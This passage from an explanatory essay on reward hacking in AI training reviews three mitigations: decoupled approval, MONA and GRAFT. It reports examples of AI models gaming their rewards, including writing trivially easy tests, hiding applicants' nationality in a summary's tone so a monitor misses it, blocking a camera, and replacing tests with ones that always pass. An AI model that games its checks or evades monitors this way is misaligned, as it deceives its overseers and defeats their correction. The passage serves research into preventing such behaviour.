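The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating the agent could receive in a given situation. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings because of what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own rating. In the third row, such an action gets the higher rating. Its advantage depends on how often the agent already takes it, because the inflated rating appears only when the agent both tampers and draws tampering as the query. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average rating for tampering is 10*p*, which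 exceeds the rating for working only when *p* is above 10%. Training would therefore make tampering rarer if it starts below that threshold and more common if it starts above it. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupling might still work while such actions are rare, but left a rigorous treatment to later work.

Researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by pushing the blocks.

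| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

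Q-learning and policy gradient are two common families of training algorithms. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate presumably reflects accidents. The best decoupled agent matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agents switched from maximising total reward to maximising immediate approval. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. But the results come from only two runs per method, and the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. A real supervisor would be less accurate, and might also find it harder to rate an action that nobody carries out.

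Decoupled approval blocks tampering that shifts all ratings equally, but it does not protect against flaws in how the judge reads the work when the exploit is part of the work itself. If a judge accepts a single punctuation mark when a language model gives it as an answer, it will accept the same answer just as readily as a query. An action whose description persuades the supervisor also earns a high rating, whether or not anyone carries it out.

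### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The agents that stopped looking for the blocks illustrate a more general idea, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed for language models. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, where an early action prepares a trick and a later one collects the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits the first action with everything that follows:

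*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> + …

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) The agent can therefore learn to prepare a trick even if no human understands the preparation. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It credits each action only with

immediate reward + approval

Here approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

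In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The correctness score counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose thorough tests and very easy ones both score 0.9 for correctness, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the easy ones with 1.09. MONA credits both with 0.09, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy.

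With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its rewards rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it received lower rewards but wrote better code. Both methods used the same reward signals.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor checking for references to nationality rarely flagged these summaries. When the researchers changed only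 the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

In the third experiment, a simple agent in a grid world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first box. An agent that planned several steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box as intended.

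These results depend on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The summariser learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. Approval can also depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

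MONA stops training from rewarding tampering in one step that a later step exploits, such as blocking the camera. The same logic should apply to gradually winning a judge's trust to mislead them later. But training can still reward corruption that takes only one step. In the coding experiment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent trained with MONA keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that already seeks reward for other reasons may still plan a multi-step hack.

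MONA's main drawback is reduced capability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Such an agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best action at every step.

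Developers can recover some of the lost capability by optimizing a few steps ahead during training. In the grid world, this helped when the approval was inaccurate, but optimizing too far ahead brought back the hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those models.

### Learning the hack in parameters that are later deleted

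Decoupled approval and MONA both change which score an action receives. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the score alone and control where in the network the model stores what it learns. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), needs a monitor that detects at least some hacks. It works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small groups of new neurons, called the "retain" and "forget" adapters.
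2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on and receives the usual reward, including for hacks.
3. If the monitor does not flag an attempt, training updates both adapters.
4. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. The doubling keeps the overall pressure towards the hack about the same, so that the monitor does not act as a hidden penalty.
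5. The model also practises with only the retain adapter switched on, usually on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.
6. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The known danger of penalising detected hacks is that the model learns undetected ones instead. This happened both in these experiments and when Uesato and colleagues tested a tampering detector in 2020.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target number and return its solution together with the test that would check it. It could hack the task by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of hack.

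| Model | Attempts with a hack of any kind |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

Before training, nearly 3% of attempts contained hacks that the monitor could not detect. After GRAFT and the deletion, hacks of all kinds came to 1.6%, so the method did not just replace detectable hacks with undetectable ones. The model's success rate on versions of the puzzles that offered no opportunity to hack also rose, by 16 or 19 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, a simpler method that adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards did equally well.

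Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations for why deleting what the model learned from detected hacks also prevents undetected ones. First, while both adapters are on, the detected hack already earns a high reward, so finding other hacks would add little. This fits the puzzle experiment, where undetected kinds of hack never became common. Second, the forget adapter may make undetected hacks likely as well, so that when one occurs, training changes the retain adapter less. Third, the forget adapter may already contain features useful for hacking in general, so that updates from undetected hacks strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The evidence for the last two explanations is weak.

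The first explanation can't account for an experiment with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that learned by imitating recorded coding work and did no exploring. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They tested the trained models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to hack. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while a model trained only on honest recordings hacked in roughly 30% of tasks. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction is not always desirable. Without the prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method.

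GRAFT can fail in several ways. In one of six toy environments, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after the forget adapter was deleted when the hacks the monitor could detect were swapped with those it couldn't. Presumably what the adapter learned from one kind of hack no longer covered the other. In another environment, the model tried to hack on every prompt, so it had no honest attempts to learn from and still lacked the intended skill after the hack was deleted. The forget adapter can also absorb useful skills, which are lost when the developer deletes it. Models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty.

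Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules with deliberate blind spots, and an LLM monitor might behave differently. The researchers also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. GRAFT needs examples of hacking to start from. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related method that needs no labelled hacks, but it suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

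In principle, GRAFT could work against all three routes to corruption, because it does not depend on how a hack obtains its reward. The evidence so far covers tampering, such as replacing a test, and flaws in simple scoring rules, such as a bonus for certain words. Ward and colleagues did not test persuasion in their reinforcement learning experiments. Persuasion would be harder, because the monitor has to recognise at least some misleading arguments, and an argument that misleads the judge may mislead the monitor too.

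### When the judge approves the wrong thing in good faith

Suppose the AI in the company records example proposes two ways to review the files. The first is to read every contract, which the reviewer rates 0.7 because it is slow. The second is to read only the contracts that the company's own lawyers marked as important. This plan will miss the incriminating contract, but the AI describes it so persuasively that the reviewer rates it 0.9.

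Nobody has tampered with anything, so decoupled approval passes on both ratings correctly and reinforces the worse plan. MONA also reinforces it, because 0.9 is the reviewer's sincere forecast. If the monitor in GRAFT finds nothing suspicious, both adapters learn to propose such plans. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a developer could call the 0.9 a corrupted reward, but reports from elsewhere won't expose it if every reviewer who reads the description agrees.

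Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the judgement of single steps, such as scalable oversight, and choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also mention that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it. Explanations help the overseer see why a plan is good, but they give the agent more opportunity to persuade.

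The overseer could make fewer such mistakes by looking at results. In the example, a later lawsuit would reveal the missed contract, and the reviewer would lower the rating. Farquhar and colleagues discuss such a proposal by Liang and colleagues, who show human raters the simulated consequences of an AI's advice to make flattery less effective. But once results influence the rating, the agent again has a reason to manipulate how those results look. A developer therefore has to decide whether the greater danger is an overseer who misjudges a plan in advance or an agent that manipulates the evidence afterwards.
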